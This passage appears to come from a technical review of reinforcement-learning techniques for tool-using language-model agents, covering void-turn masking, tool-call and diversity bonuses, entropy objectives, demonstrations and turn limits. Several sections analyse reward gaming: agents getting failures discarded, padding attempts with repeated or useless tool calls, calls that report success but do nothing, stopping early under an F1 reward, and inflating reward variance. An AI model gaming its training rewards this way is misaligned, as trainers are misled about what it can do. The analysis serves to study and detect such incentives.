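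They compared the rule with several alternatives, starting each time from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The table gives scores on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems. Because the alternatives were unstable, their scores are the highest each reached within 1,000 gradient steps.

| Treatment | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 20.8 | 73.1 |
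| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask tokens with the highest probability ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| End the attempt at a void turn, but still train on it | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Mask attempts with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Without filtering, the multi-turn agent scored slightly lower on AIME24 than a model trained without tools, which reached 22.1. The void-turn rule more than doubled the agent's score and kept the gradient norm stable. *SimpleTIR* also did better than ZeroTIR, another method that trains a base model to use Python without demonstrations. ZeroTIR scored 39.6 on AIME24 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 48 with a 32-billion-parameter one. *SimpleTIR* scored 59.9 at the larger size.

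The most informative comparison is with runs that ended attempts at a void turn but still trained on them. Ending the attempt stops the agent from adding more nonsense, but AIME24 success rose only to 26.1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing the penalty on these attempts. This fits both reasons Xue and colleagues give for masking, that it removes large gradients and that it protects good early turns.

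An experiment could separate the two reasons by masking only the void turn and everything after it. The early turns would still be penalized for the failure, but the most improbable tokens would no longer affect training. If training stayed stable but scores remained low, unfair penalties on early turns would be the more likely problem.

The full method also allowed longer responses and up to 10 turns instead of 5 once response length had stopped growing. Unstable runs might never have reached that stage, which could explain some of the difference in scores. It probably explains little of the difference on AIME24, where Xue and colleagues found no clear benefit from more turns.

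Training can also penalize or retry a malformed turn instead of masking it. *RAGEN* subtracts 0.1 from the reward for an invalid response, while *Search-R1* prompts the agent to rethink and lets it continue. Retrying preserves the attempt and lets the agent practice recovering, but it leaves the malformed text in the context for later turns.

The definition of a void turn also has to fit the task. In customer service, an agent may need to ask for an order number before it can do anything else. Its question contains neither a tool call nor a final answer, so the *SimpleTIR* rule would discard a sensible attempt. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their indicator may not apply outside the kind of tool use they studied.

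### Does a masked attempt still count in the average?

After masking an attempt, researchers must still decide whether to include its reward in the group's mean and standard deviation. In the earlier example of four attempts, with one success, two wrong answers and one broken query, this decision applies to the broken query.

| Attempt | Advantage if the masked reward counts | Advantage if it does not |
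|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Broken query | Masked | Masked |

Counting the masked reward gives the success more credit and the wrong answers a smaller penalty. The advantages of the unmasked attempts then add up to +0.58 instead of 0, so the update encourages those attempts overall. The difference is larger when three attempts have void turns and one succeeds. Counting all four rewards gives the success an advantage of +1.73, but leaving out the masked ones gives it 0, because there is no other reward to compare it with.

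Xue and colleagues write that they mask the loss, but also that they remove the attempt from the batch before the update. Masking suggests that the reward still counts, while removal suggests that it may not, so someone reproducing the method would need to check the code.

### Can an agent learn to get its failures discarded?

Masking void turns can make them a better choice than a wrong answer. Suppose half of the attempts in a group succeed, but the agent has reached a point where it has only a 10% chance of success. If it continues, its average advantage before standardising is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. A void turn that earns 0 gets −0.5, so training slightly favours continuing. If the trainer masks void turns, they get no penalty, so training makes continuing less likely and void turns relatively more likely.

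For this to happen, the agent only has to produce a void turn occasionally when it is likely to fail. It doesn't have to intend to avoid the penalty. The incentive disappears when continuing gives at least the group's average chance of success, so it would mostly affect attempts that are already going badly.

This calculation shows a possible side effect, but not how common it is. In *SimpleTIR*, the benefits of masking clearly outweighed any such incentive. A trainer can look for the problem by tracking the share of masked attempts and the success rate among the rest. If both rise, the agent may be discarding harder cases instead of solving them.

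Wang and colleagues warn that prompt filtering has a different weakness, because a capable model might artificially increase reward variance so that the filter keeps its prompts. Ordinary training would not obviously teach this, since the model earns no extra reward when the trainer keeps a prompt.

### Should training ignore attempts that run out of turns?

The same incentive affects truncated attempts. Masking them avoids penalizing an agent that ran out of turns but may have been close to the answer, but it also avoids penalizing an agent that repeated one search until it reached the limit.

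In the earlier example, an agent has narrowed the Danish monarch to three candidates. If almost all the other attempts guess, the group's average reward is one third. The table compares several ways of continuing by their advantage before standardising, counting a masked attempt's advantage as 0.

| What the agent does | Expected reward | Average advantage if truncation scores 0 | Average advantage if truncation is masked |
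|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses now | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Continues, finishes 40% of the time and is then right 80% of the time | 0.32 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| Continues, finishes 5% of the time and is then right 80% of the time | 0.04 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| Repeats the same search until the limit | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

Scoring truncation as 0 slightly discourages the agent from continuing, even though continuing is almost as good as guessing and would give the agent useful practice. Masking truncated trajectories strongly encourages continuing. But it also favours continuing when the agent finishes only 5% of the time, and treats an endless loop as no worse than a guess.

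The void-turn rule in *SimpleTIR* masks only some truncated attempts. If a token limit cuts off a response before its code is complete, that turn is void and the trainer masks the attempt. But if the agent writes complete code in every turn and reaches the turn limit without an answer, no turn is void and the trainer still penalizes the attempt.

The software agents in *EvoTrainer* may illustrate the risk. As their attempts grew longer, the trainer filtered out more of them. One would expect this if long failures escaped a penalty, but the run had no matched comparison in which the trainer penalised them.

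Letting the agent guess an answer when it reaches the limit, as in the earlier example, avoids part of the dilemma. An agent that has gathered useful facts can then earn a reward for them, while one that has repeated a single search will usually do no better than before. Where a forced answer makes no sense, as with half-finished software, the trainer could mask only truncated attempts that were still producing new results and still penalize those that had started repeating themselves.

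## Can bonuses for tool use and diversity keep agents exploring?

When every attempt at a question stops after one search, a filter can only drop the group. A bonus for tool use can do more, because it gives a higher reward to any attempt that happens to search twice. Such bonuses have kept tool use high in several training runs, but it is less clear that the extra calls helped the agents answer correctly.

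### Paying for every call

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images by writing Python code, for example to crop or enlarge part of a picture. Earlier agents of this kind had made fewer and fewer calls during training. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues used the reward

R = correct + 0.1 × number of tool calls × correct

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer after three calls earns 1.3, and a wrong answer earns 0 however many calls came before it.

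When they trained the model without the bonus, the average number of calls fell quickly and settled at a low level, whereas with the bonus it rose. Accuracy, averaged over seven image benchmarks, was slightly higher without the bonus at first and fell behind only after step 500, so a shorter experiment would have made the bonus look harmful. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), another study of image agents, found less benefit from a bonus for successful tool use, which raised the share of attempts with at least one call from about 20% to 100% but brought only marginal gains.

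A bonus like this can reward useless calls. Suppose an agent can answer an easy question correctly 90% of the time after one search, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. Repeating the same search two more times leaves the answer unchanged but raises the expected reward to 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. The repeats would still earn a higher expected reward than a single search if the extra text in the context lowered accuracy to 77%.

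The next table shows the advantages if four attempts at this question are all correct and one of them contains the two pointless repeats.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Standard GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search (three attempts) | 1.1 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| One search and two repeats | 1.3 | +0.15 | +1.73 |

Standard GRPO would encourage the repeats as strongly as it encouraged the only correct answer in the first Danish example. Zhao and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the repeats get only +0.15. A correct answer that used one search would get +0.83 if the other three answers were wrong.

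### How much does the sampling method contribute?

The *PyVision-RL* trainer samples twice as many groups as it needs. It removes attempts that broke the connection with the environment and groups whose rewards are all equal, then keeps the groups with the largest standard deviation in reward. This ranking should also limit the incentive to pad an attempt with tool calls. In the table's group, where the attempts' rewards differ only by the bonus, the standard deviation is 0.09, compared with 0.48 for a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The trainer would therefore usually drop the table's group.

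Zhao and colleagues measured a related effect, in which some correct attempts get a negative advantage because they contain fewer tool calls than other correct attempts. Ranking greatly reduced the share of these attempts throughout training. With eight attempts and at most three calls in each, a correct attempt can get a negative advantage this way only if at least seven attempts are correct.

The run with the ranking but without the bonus made fewer tool calls, so the ranking did not sustain tool use by itself. Removing the ranking lowered accuracy mainly in the early stages, while the bonus helped later. The published comparison of tool calls doesn't include a run with the bonus but without the ranking, so it is unclear whether the bonus needs the ranking to work well.

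Another approach is to make unproductive calls lower the reward. In *ASTRA* (2026), an agent that solves m of n sub-tasks in c calls earns an F1 score, the harmonic mean of m/n and m/c. This simplifies to

2m / (n + c)

*ASTRA* compared this score with rewarding either share alone and reports that F1 kept training stable, without runaway tool use or too few calls. But F1 can still favour stopping early. An agent that has found Utzon and 1918 in two searches has solved two of three sub-tasks and scores 4/5 = 0.80. If finding the king takes two more searches, its score rises to 6/7 = 0.86. If it takes three, the score falls to 6/8 = 0.75, so the agent scores higher by stopping before it answers the question.

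### Paying only for new changes

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that operates desktop software. The agent can click and type using screenshots, or call a tool that, for example, sets a spreadsheet cell directly. Before this training, it called a tool on only 23.9% of the tasks where one was applicable.

Under their rule, a call earns a bonus if it runs without an error, uses a tool that can change something, and doesn't repeat an earlier call with the same arguments. This bonus doesn't depend on the final result, unlike the one in *PyVision-RL*.

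| Call | *PyVision-RL* | *Screenshots or Tools?* |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier call in a successful attempt | Bonus | No bonus |
| Only reads information in a successful attempt | Bonus | No bonus |
| Makes a new change in a failed attempt | No bonus | Bonus |
| Reports success but changes nothing, in a successful attempt | Bonus | Bonus, if the call is new |

The trainer standardises the rewards, then adds 0.1 to the advantage of each qualifying step. Fan and colleagues calculated that including the bonus in the attempt's total reward would dilute it to about 0.0001 per step. Added afterwards, it is larger than the outcome's contribution to the advantage, which is typically about 0.07. A qualifying call in a failed attempt therefore gets roughly −0.07 + 0.10 = +0.03. The bonus outweighs the negative tool credit, which TACA instead corrects by comparing tokens within a group.

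The bonus also depended on the KL penalty. Penalizing drift from the original model cancelled the bonus. Fan and colleagues instead penalized drift from the model that had produced the current batch.

With this setup, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the agent called a tool rose from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps. The share also rose, from 0.02 to 0.29, when the agent always chose its most probable token. But the agent solved no more of the tasks held out from training. None of 48 such tasks showed a lasting change from failure to success, and accuracy on the seven held-out spreadsheet tasks that involved tools stayed the same.

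Between 98% and 100% of the calls ran without an error, but they often did nothing useful. None of 23 find-and-replace calls and none of 16 format conversions achieved its purpose. A find-and-replace call that matches no text still returns a success status, so it can earn the bonus. The rule prevents exact repetition but doesn't check whether the arguments make sense.

Fan and colleagues also tried training the agent to imitate tool calls from better-than-average attempts, and adding tool documentation to the prompt. Both increased tool use but didn't improve accuracy. They conclude that the agent needs better examples of how to use the tools, not a different reward. Each configuration was trained only once, and seven spreadsheet tasks are too few to rule out a small gain. Still, the failed calls support their explanation.

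This rule would do nothing for a search agent, because searches only read information. A closer equivalent would be a bonus for each search that returns new documents, although an agent could still earn it by finding irrelevant ones.

### Bonuses that create ties

Small bonuses can also remove the differences in reward that GRPO depends on. In software runs with *EvoTrainer*, Chen and colleagues rewarded agents for passing hidden tests and added two bonuses, one for searching the code before editing it and one for running tests after an edit. Each bonus initially had a weight of 0.1, which produced ties across a substantial share of attempts, so they raised the weight for testing to 0.15.

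Suppose four attempts all fail the hidden tests. Two search before editing but don't test, and the other two test but don't search first. Each behaviour earns either its full bonus or nothing.

| Behaviour | Reward, equal weights | Advantage | Reward, unequal weights | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches but doesn't test | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −1 |
| Tests but doesn't search | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | +1 |

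The unequal weights break the tie, but GRPO turns a difference of 0.05 into advantages of −1 and +1. Training now discourages searching without testing, even though the reward should also encourage searching. This helps only if testing is more valuable than searching. The published results don't isolate the effect of the new weights, because the same version also changed the correctness reward and the filter.

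Chen and colleagues later added a third bonus of 0.1 for following instructions, scored by a language model. Before using it in training, they applied it to old attempts and found that it made rewards differ within 45% of the groups that had equal correctness rewards. In the 9-billion-parameter model's training, the share of groups with equal rewards fell from 50.0% to 27.5% and the score rose from 36.30 to 38.16. The 27.5% is exactly what one would calculate from the test on old attempts (50% × 0.55), so it may not be a separate measurement. The gain also comes from a single training seed. The bonus can rank failed attempts by how well they followed instructions, but not by how close they came to fixing the software.

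### Variety in wording, actions and strategies

The bonuses described so far reward particular behaviours. Other objectives try to keep an agent's attempts varied, but they preserve different kinds of variety.

Two attempts at the Danish question differ only in wording if one begins "First I need the architect", the other begins "Let me identify the designer", and both run the same search. They also differ in actions if one then searches again while the other opens a web page. They differ in strategy if one finds the birth year and looks up who reigned then, while the other starts with a list of Danish reigns and uses it to check possible birth years. *Diversity Over Frequency* makes a similar distinction for image agents by measuring the variety of their written reasoning separately from the variety of the regions they crop.

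The difference also affects how useful repeated attempts are. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning can raise Pass@1, the success rate of one attempt, while lowering Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. For example, an agent that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has a Pass@1 and a Pass@8 of 50%. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each question on every independent attempt has a lower Pass@1, but its Pass@8 is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. Varying only the first agent's wording would not help it solve the other questions.

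### Entropy bonuses

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EPO*, argue that the main problem in training agents over many turns is wild swings in entropy, more than low entropy. They therefore combine an entropy bonus with a smoothing penalty and minimise

policy loss − λ × (entropy − β × smoothing penalty)

The smoothing penalty applies to every token whose entropy lies outside a range around the average from earlier training steps. For example, if the past average is 0.8 and the limits are set, for illustration, at half and one and a half times that average, the range is 0.4 to 1.2. Tokens with entropies of 0.1 and 1.5 are then both 0.3 outside it. The weight λ sets the strength of both terms, and β starts at 2 and moves towards 1 during training.

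Xu and colleagues tested EPO on two Qwen2.5 models, a 3-billion-parameter one in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and a 7-billion-parameter one in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The table gives average success over three seeds after training had settled.

| Task and algorithm | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
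| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

The gain is very large in one of the four comparisons and small in two. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO's more aggressive updates amplify the swings in entropy. That would explain the result on ScienceWorld but not PPO's small gain on ALFWorld, where the average of each seed's highest score with PPO fell from 95.8% to 85.4%.

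On ScienceWorld, an entropy bonus without smoothing levelled off at a success rate of 50% to 60%, compared with 80% to 100% for the full method, so both parts seem to help. Xu and colleagues also tried giving early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones, to encourage exploration first and reliable execution later. This did worse than weighting all turns equally. They argue that a trainer can't control the turns separately because all turns share model parameters.

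EPO acts on tokens, so it doesn't distinguish a new plan from a new way of phrasing the old one. The smoothing penalty can also apply to tokens that should be certain, such as the closing tag of a tool call. The results show that success was higher when entropy was steadier, but they don't show that the agents tried more strategies.

### Higher clipping limits and new branches

Raising the upper clipping limit lets training increase the probability of unlikely but successful actions faster. Suppose an action has a 1% probability and succeeds whenever the agent tries it. If each batch can raise its probability by at most 20%, it takes at least 13 batches to reach 10%. With a limit of 28%, it takes at least 10. The higher limit has the same effect on any rewarded token, including those in an unusual phrase that happened to appear in a successful attempt.

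Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*, tested DAPO, which uses this higher limit, and found no average gain over GRPO. DAPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect. They also report that entropy often collapsed with methods that change the clipping rule.

Dong and colleagues' method, AEPO, builds on ARPO, which saves computation by starting several continuations from one unfinished attempt. ARPO branches where the model is uncertain after a tool call. Dong and colleagues found that 93.4% of branches came from one to three attempts, because uncertain turns tend to follow one another. AEPO reduces the chance of branching again after each consecutive branch, multiplying the branching score by 0.8 after one branch, 0.6 after two and 0 after five.

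AEPO also changes the update. A rewarded token that passes the upper clipping limit still contributes to the gradient, with a capped weight. In addition, AEPO multiplies each token's advantage by

1 + 0.2 × standardised entropy

For a token whose entropy is one standard deviation above average, AEPO changes an advantage of +1.73 to +2.08 and an advantage of −0.58 to −0.70. It therefore makes larger updates on uncertain choices, whether those updates encourage or discourage them.

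The table gives success on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web research, and average scores on ten mathematics and question-answering tasks.

| Method | GAIA, Qwen3-8B | GAIA, Qwen3-14B | Ten tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | Ten tasks, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.0 | 36.9 | 56.5 | 51.1 |
| DAPO | not tested | not tested | 54.8 | 50.4 |
| ARPO | 38.8 | 43.7 | 58.3 | 55.3 |
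| AEPO | 45.6 | 47.6 | 60.1 | 56.3 |

AEPO has the best score in every column. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so AEPO's lead over ARPO with the smaller Qwen3 model would be seven questions. AEPO also made about half as many tool calls as GRPO or the methods that change clipping, so wider exploration doesn't necessarily require more tool calls.

The evidence that AEPO's attempts were more varied is weaker. Dong and colleagues grouped about 7,600 attempts by the similarity of their text and found 62 clusters for AEPO, compared with 54 for ARPO. But the attempts came from 640 problems, so the clusters may partly reflect the problems' topics. Clustering the attempts at each problem separately would better test variety in strategy.

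### Rewarding attempts that differ

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, let the trainer choose what should vary. In ALFWorld, they described each attempt either by the types of action it contained or by the places the agent visited. A bonus shared by the whole group would cancel out, so each attempt instead gets credit according to its average distance from the others:

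new advantage = old advantage + λ × standardised distance

Suppose three attempts visit the same places and the fourth takes a different route, at a distance of 1 from each of them. The average distance to the other attempts is 1/3 for each of the three similar attempts and 1 for the fourth. These standardise to −0.58 and +1.73. With λ at 0.3, each similar attempt's advantage falls by 0.17 and the fourth's rises by 0.52.

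The diversity credit doesn't depend on success. If all four attempts fail, their ordinary advantages are zero, but the unusual attempt still gets +0.52. If three agents search the house thoroughly and the fourth gives up immediately, giving up may be the most distinctive behaviour in the group and so earn the credit. A trainer could avoid this by giving diversity credit only to successful attempts.

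Fu and colleagues compared their method, TJPO, with GiGPO, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also penalised repeated tokens when the trained GiGPO agent generated text, which changes wording without further training. They measured variety only among successful attempts.

| Method | Success | Variety of action types | Variety of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| GiGPO, penalty for any reused token | 90.8% | 0.046 | 0.090 |
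| GiGPO, repetition penalty | 92.3% | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| TJPO, varied actions | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| TJPO, varied places | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

The penalties on wording hardly changed what the agent did, while TJPO increased the kind of variety it targeted. Success fell by about one percentage point when TJPO targeted variety in places and by nearly five when it targeted variety in actions. The drop also depends on how the trainer measures variety. A version that scores how much of the range of possible behaviour the whole group covers kept success at 91.6% and more than doubled the matching measure of action variety.

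Agents visited different places without making their attempts much longer, which suggests they were not just taking detours. Attempts averaged 9.7 steps, compared with 9.2 for GiGPO, and a stronger diversity credit reduced the average to 8.1. Fu and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful, on tasks with known alternative solutions. When users ruled out certain locations, TJPO completed 8.3 percentage points more tasks within the rules than GiGPO, and when something in the environment changed, it completed 7.5 points more. This is the best evidence among these methods for variety in strategy, because the agents had to find another way to complete the task.

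*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) rewarded an agent for using a wider range of tools within each attempt. Without this reward, the number of different tools per attempt dropped quickly, and performance levelled off early and ended lower. A separate reward for efficiency kept the agent from adding redundant calls. However, the variety reward only measures variety within an attempt, so an agent could score well by using the same five tools in the same order every time.

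### When less variety is the right result

An agent that has found a better method for a task should use it more often. Suppose one method succeeds 95% of the time and another 60%. An agent that uses both equally often succeeds 77.5% of the time. Always using the better one adds 17.5 percentage points and removes all variety. An objective that keeps the agent using both equally often would prevent this improvement.

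Some of the successful runs above became less varied, as measured by entropy. As PPO with EPO improved on ScienceWorld, token entropy fell from about 1.2 to 0.3. In *PyVision-RL*, entropy also fell steadily while accuracy and the number of tool calls rose.

Variety is more valuable early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know which route is better, and after training if routes can become blocked or users can make several attempts. TJPO's gains came from tasks chosen for having alternative solutions, so they don't show that an agent needs several strategies for a task with only one good solution.

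A decline in tool use can also be appropriate. *Diversity Over Frequency* reports that tool calls can help an agent learn even if it rarely makes them by the end of training. A bonus that lasts throughout training would keep rewarding those calls after the agent no longer needed them. A trainer could test whether the agent still needs them by removing the bonus late in a run like the one in *PyVision-RL*. If calls fell but accuracy on new tasks held steady, the agent no longer needed the extra calls. If accuracy fell too, the calls were useful, but the reward for correct answers was not enough to keep the agent making them.

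## How do demonstrations and turn limits shape later reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the agent's attempts. If an agent chooses to make another tool call with probability 0.5 each time, it makes nine or more calls in 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, of its attempts, and only about 1.5% of groups of eight attempts contain one that long. If the probability is 0.9, the figures are 39% and 98%. A trainer can raise these odds without changing the reward, either by first training the model to imitate demonstrations, which is called a cold start, or by changing how many turns an attempt may take.

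### Five starting points

In *ASTER*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that already reasons at length in text, to solve mathematics problems with Python. They ran reinforcement learning from five starting points.

| Starting point | Source of demonstrations | Tool use during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | None | Drifts to a minimum | Below *ASTER* |
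| Direct training, reward requires a tool call | None | Rises, then often falls back to shallow checks | Below *ASTER* |
| ReTool | Text solutions with the calculations rewritten as code | Rises, then drops to a low level | Levels off early, no better than direct training |
| DemyAgent | Solutions by a model specialised in code | About 4 calls per attempt | No better than direct training |
| *ASTER* | 45,000 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B | Stays high | Highest throughout |

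Most ReTool and DemyAgent demonstrations contain only one or two tool calls, and fewer than 2% contain more than ten. About half of the *ASTER* demonstrations contain at most one call, but about 4,000 contain at least nine. A minority of long demonstrations was apparently enough to keep tool use high.

About 90% of the problems in both the ReTool and *ASTER* sets were easy for the model, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The sets also differ in size and in which model wrote the solutions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of calls.

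Direct training may have led the model to use the tool less because the model was already strong in text, scoring 72.7% on the AIME 2025 competition problems without any tool. With an outcome reward, a call increases the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer more likely, and a model with little practice using the tool may not gain much from it.

### The smallest set gave the best result

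Zhang and colleagues then split their 45,000 demonstrations by number of tool calls and ran the same reinforcement learning after each cold start. The third column is calculated from their settings of six passes through the data in batches of 128.

| Demonstrations | Number | Supervised updates | Rank on AIME 2025 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 calls | 4,000 | about 190 | 1 |
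| All | 45,000 | about 2,100 | 2 |
| At most 5 calls | 37,000 | about 1,700 | 3 |
| At most 1 call | 22,000 | about 1,000 | 4 |

A less accurate model was the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In the full *ASTER* method, the cold start on the 4,000 long demonstrations lowered the model's score on AIME 2025 from 72.7% to 54.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.0%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.3% to 19.0% after the cold start and rose to 59.6% after reinforcement learning.

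Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the agent tries during reinforcement learning. Imitating another model's solutions disrupted the agent's own reasoning, but it also made long sequences of tool calls common enough for reinforcement learning to improve them. An agent that had learned to make one call had few longer attempts to learn from. Consistent with this explanation, entropy stayed higher after the cold start with long demonstrations, and the number of calls during reinforcement learning stayed close to the pattern in each set of demonstrations.

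The number of calls may not fully explain the ranking. Harder problems probably need more calls, so the 4,000 long demonstrations may also cover harder problems. The difficulty check compared the *ASTER* set with ReTool's, not the subsets with each other. Training on the smallest set also involved far fewer supervised updates, which may have preserved more of the original model's ability. The number of updates can't explain the whole ranking, because the 22,000 demonstrations with at most one call did worse than the 37,000 with at most five, despite involving fewer updates. A cleaner test would use 4,000 demonstrations from each subset, on matched problems, and repeat the training with several seeds.

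Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions in which every call ran successfully, so the agent saw no demonstrations of how to recover from a crash and had to learn this during reinforcement learning.

### Demonstrations from random plans

Researchers can also create long demonstrations deliberately. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search the web and open pages. They wanted to correct the agents' tendency to answer after too few searches and hardly ever open a page.

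For each question, a program draws a plan of three to eight actions. The first is always a search, and each later action is a search or a page visit with equal probability. For the Danish question, the plan might be to search, open a page, and search twice more. Qwen3-32B then tries to answer the question by following the plan. Putting the plan in the prompt had limited effect, so the program also starts each of the model's thoughts with a cue, such as a suggestion to examine one of the pages it has found.

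| Prompt | Average tool calls | Attempts that follow the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.40 | no plan |
| With a plan | 2.05 | 28% |
| With a plan and cues | 4.36 | 77% |

The program keeps attempts with a correct answer and valid format, and another model rewrites the thoughts so that the cues sound natural. Because plan length is random, a question doesn't get a long plan just because it is hard. The filter brings back some of the link between difficulty and plan length, since long plans may succeed more often on certain questions. It also keeps attempts with needless searches if the final answer is correct.

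After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.580 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.547 for SimpleDeepSearcher, the best rival method, and 0.512 for *Search-R1*. An ordinary cold start led to fewer tool calls and lower accuracy. The reward under Zeng and colleagues' method trailed the others at first and overtook them only later, so a trainer comparing the runs early would have chosen the wrong one.

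The next table shows what happened when they changed one part of the method.

| Version | Multi-step questions | GPQA (science) | WebWalkerQA (websites) | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.510 |
| No cues in the demonstrations | 0.609 | 0.511 | 0.411 | 0.472 |
| Less random sampling in reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.414 | 0.375 | 0.455 |
| Limit of 6 turns instead of 8 | 0.624 | 0.438 | 0.456 | 0.502 |
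| Unfinished attempts penalised, not masked | 0.631 | 0.457 | 0.432 | 0.497 |

Removing the cues lowered three scores but raised the one for science questions, where extra searching may be less useful. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 hurt performance more than removing the cues did on every benchmark, so a good cold start doesn't replace exploration during reinforcement learning. The last row adds some evidence for masking truncated attempts, which made up 10% to 15% of the total. Zeng and colleagues still included the rewards of masked attempts in the group average.

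### Training with 10 calls or 50

Reducing the limit from 8 turns to 6 lowered all four of these scores, but Zeng and colleagues applied the same limit in training and testing. Zhang and colleagues varied the training and testing limits separately. Starting from their 4,000 long demonstrations, they trained one agent with a limit of 10 tool calls and another with a limit of 50, then tested both under limits from 2 to 256.

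| Calls allowed in the test | Trained with 10 | Trained with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| 256 | 77.7% | 83.0% |

The agent trained with a limit of 50 calls scores 5.3 points higher than the agent trained with 10 when both are allowed 256 calls, but 19.2 points lower when both are allowed 2. Their curves cross at a limit in between. If every task allowed either 2 or 256 calls, the agent trained with 10 would score higher on average once more than about 22% of tasks had the 2-call limit.

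The problem raised earlier about agents that learn to hurry appears here, along with its reverse. One agent gains less from a generous limit, and the other hasn't learned to finish within a tight one. Both also scored low with two calls. If the benchmark is AIME 2025, as in the comparison of demonstrations, they did worse with two calls than the original model did with none.

The demonstrations may have made the tighter training limit look worse than it is. They all contained at least nine calls, so an agent that imitated them would often have run into a limit of 10. The limit might have hurt an agent less if it had started out used to making fewer calls.

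### Starting with short attempts

Other trainers start with a low turn limit and raise it as the agent improves. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thinking vs. Doing* by training Gemma 3 12B to operate websites.

They first checked whether the untrained agent was stopping too early. Whenever it declared a task complete, they asked it to think again and let it continue. Its success rate on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, rose from 23% to at least 28%. This method resembles the test for premature termination described earlier, although asking the agent to think again also hints that something may be wrong. On map tasks, repeated checking sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

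Shen and colleagues trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps and had the model imitate only successful attempts. With a limit of 5, the training data contained only short attempts, even if most tasks need longer. The agent learned fast, but its performance later fell, and it often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30 steps. With a limit of 20, successful attempts also contained detours, such as clicking random links, and the agent imitated those too. It learned slowly and became more reliable only after several rounds.

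To get the benefits of both, they raised the limit from 10 to 30 during training. They tried two schedules, where i is the training round:

additive limit = min(10 + i, 30)

multiplicative limit = min(10 × i, 30)

The additive schedule raises the turn limit to only 20 by the tenth round, while the multiplicative one reaches 30 by the third. After ten rounds, the agent trained on the additive schedule solved 29.50% of the 62 test tasks and the one trained on the multiplicative schedule solved 32.25%, a difference of less than two tasks. The additive schedule also did about as well as a fixed limit of 20, so raising the limit slowly didn't clearly help by itself.

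The larger experiments used the multiplicative schedule and also included WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

| Limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The rising limit clearly did better than a fixed limit of 30, which left the agent worse than the untrained model on WebVoyager. Its advantage over a fixed limit of 10 is less certain, because the gap of 2.3 points on the 812 WebArena tasks is only about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. When an action failed, the agent with the rising limit often went back to a search engine instead of trying something else on the site, and it scored 45.2% on GitHub tasks, compared with 70.9% for the agent limited to 10 steps.

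*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested turn limits with Qwen2.5-7B, without first fine-tuning the model on demonstrations. On search questions, performance rose quickly and then collapsed with a limit of 10 turns. With a limit of 5, training was stable but performance levelled off. Raising the limit in phases gave the best final result.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Ordinary training | Limit raised in phases |
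|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 50 | 22% | 26% |
| Search questions | 400 | 34% | 38.25% |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 100 | 89% | 91% |

The task counts for WebArena and the search questions are inferred from the scores. The rising limit did better each time, but the difference on WebArena and TextCraft is two tasks. Xi and colleagues claim a gain above 10% on WebArena. This seems to rest on the 16% score their text gives for ordinary training, but their results by type of website add up to 22%.

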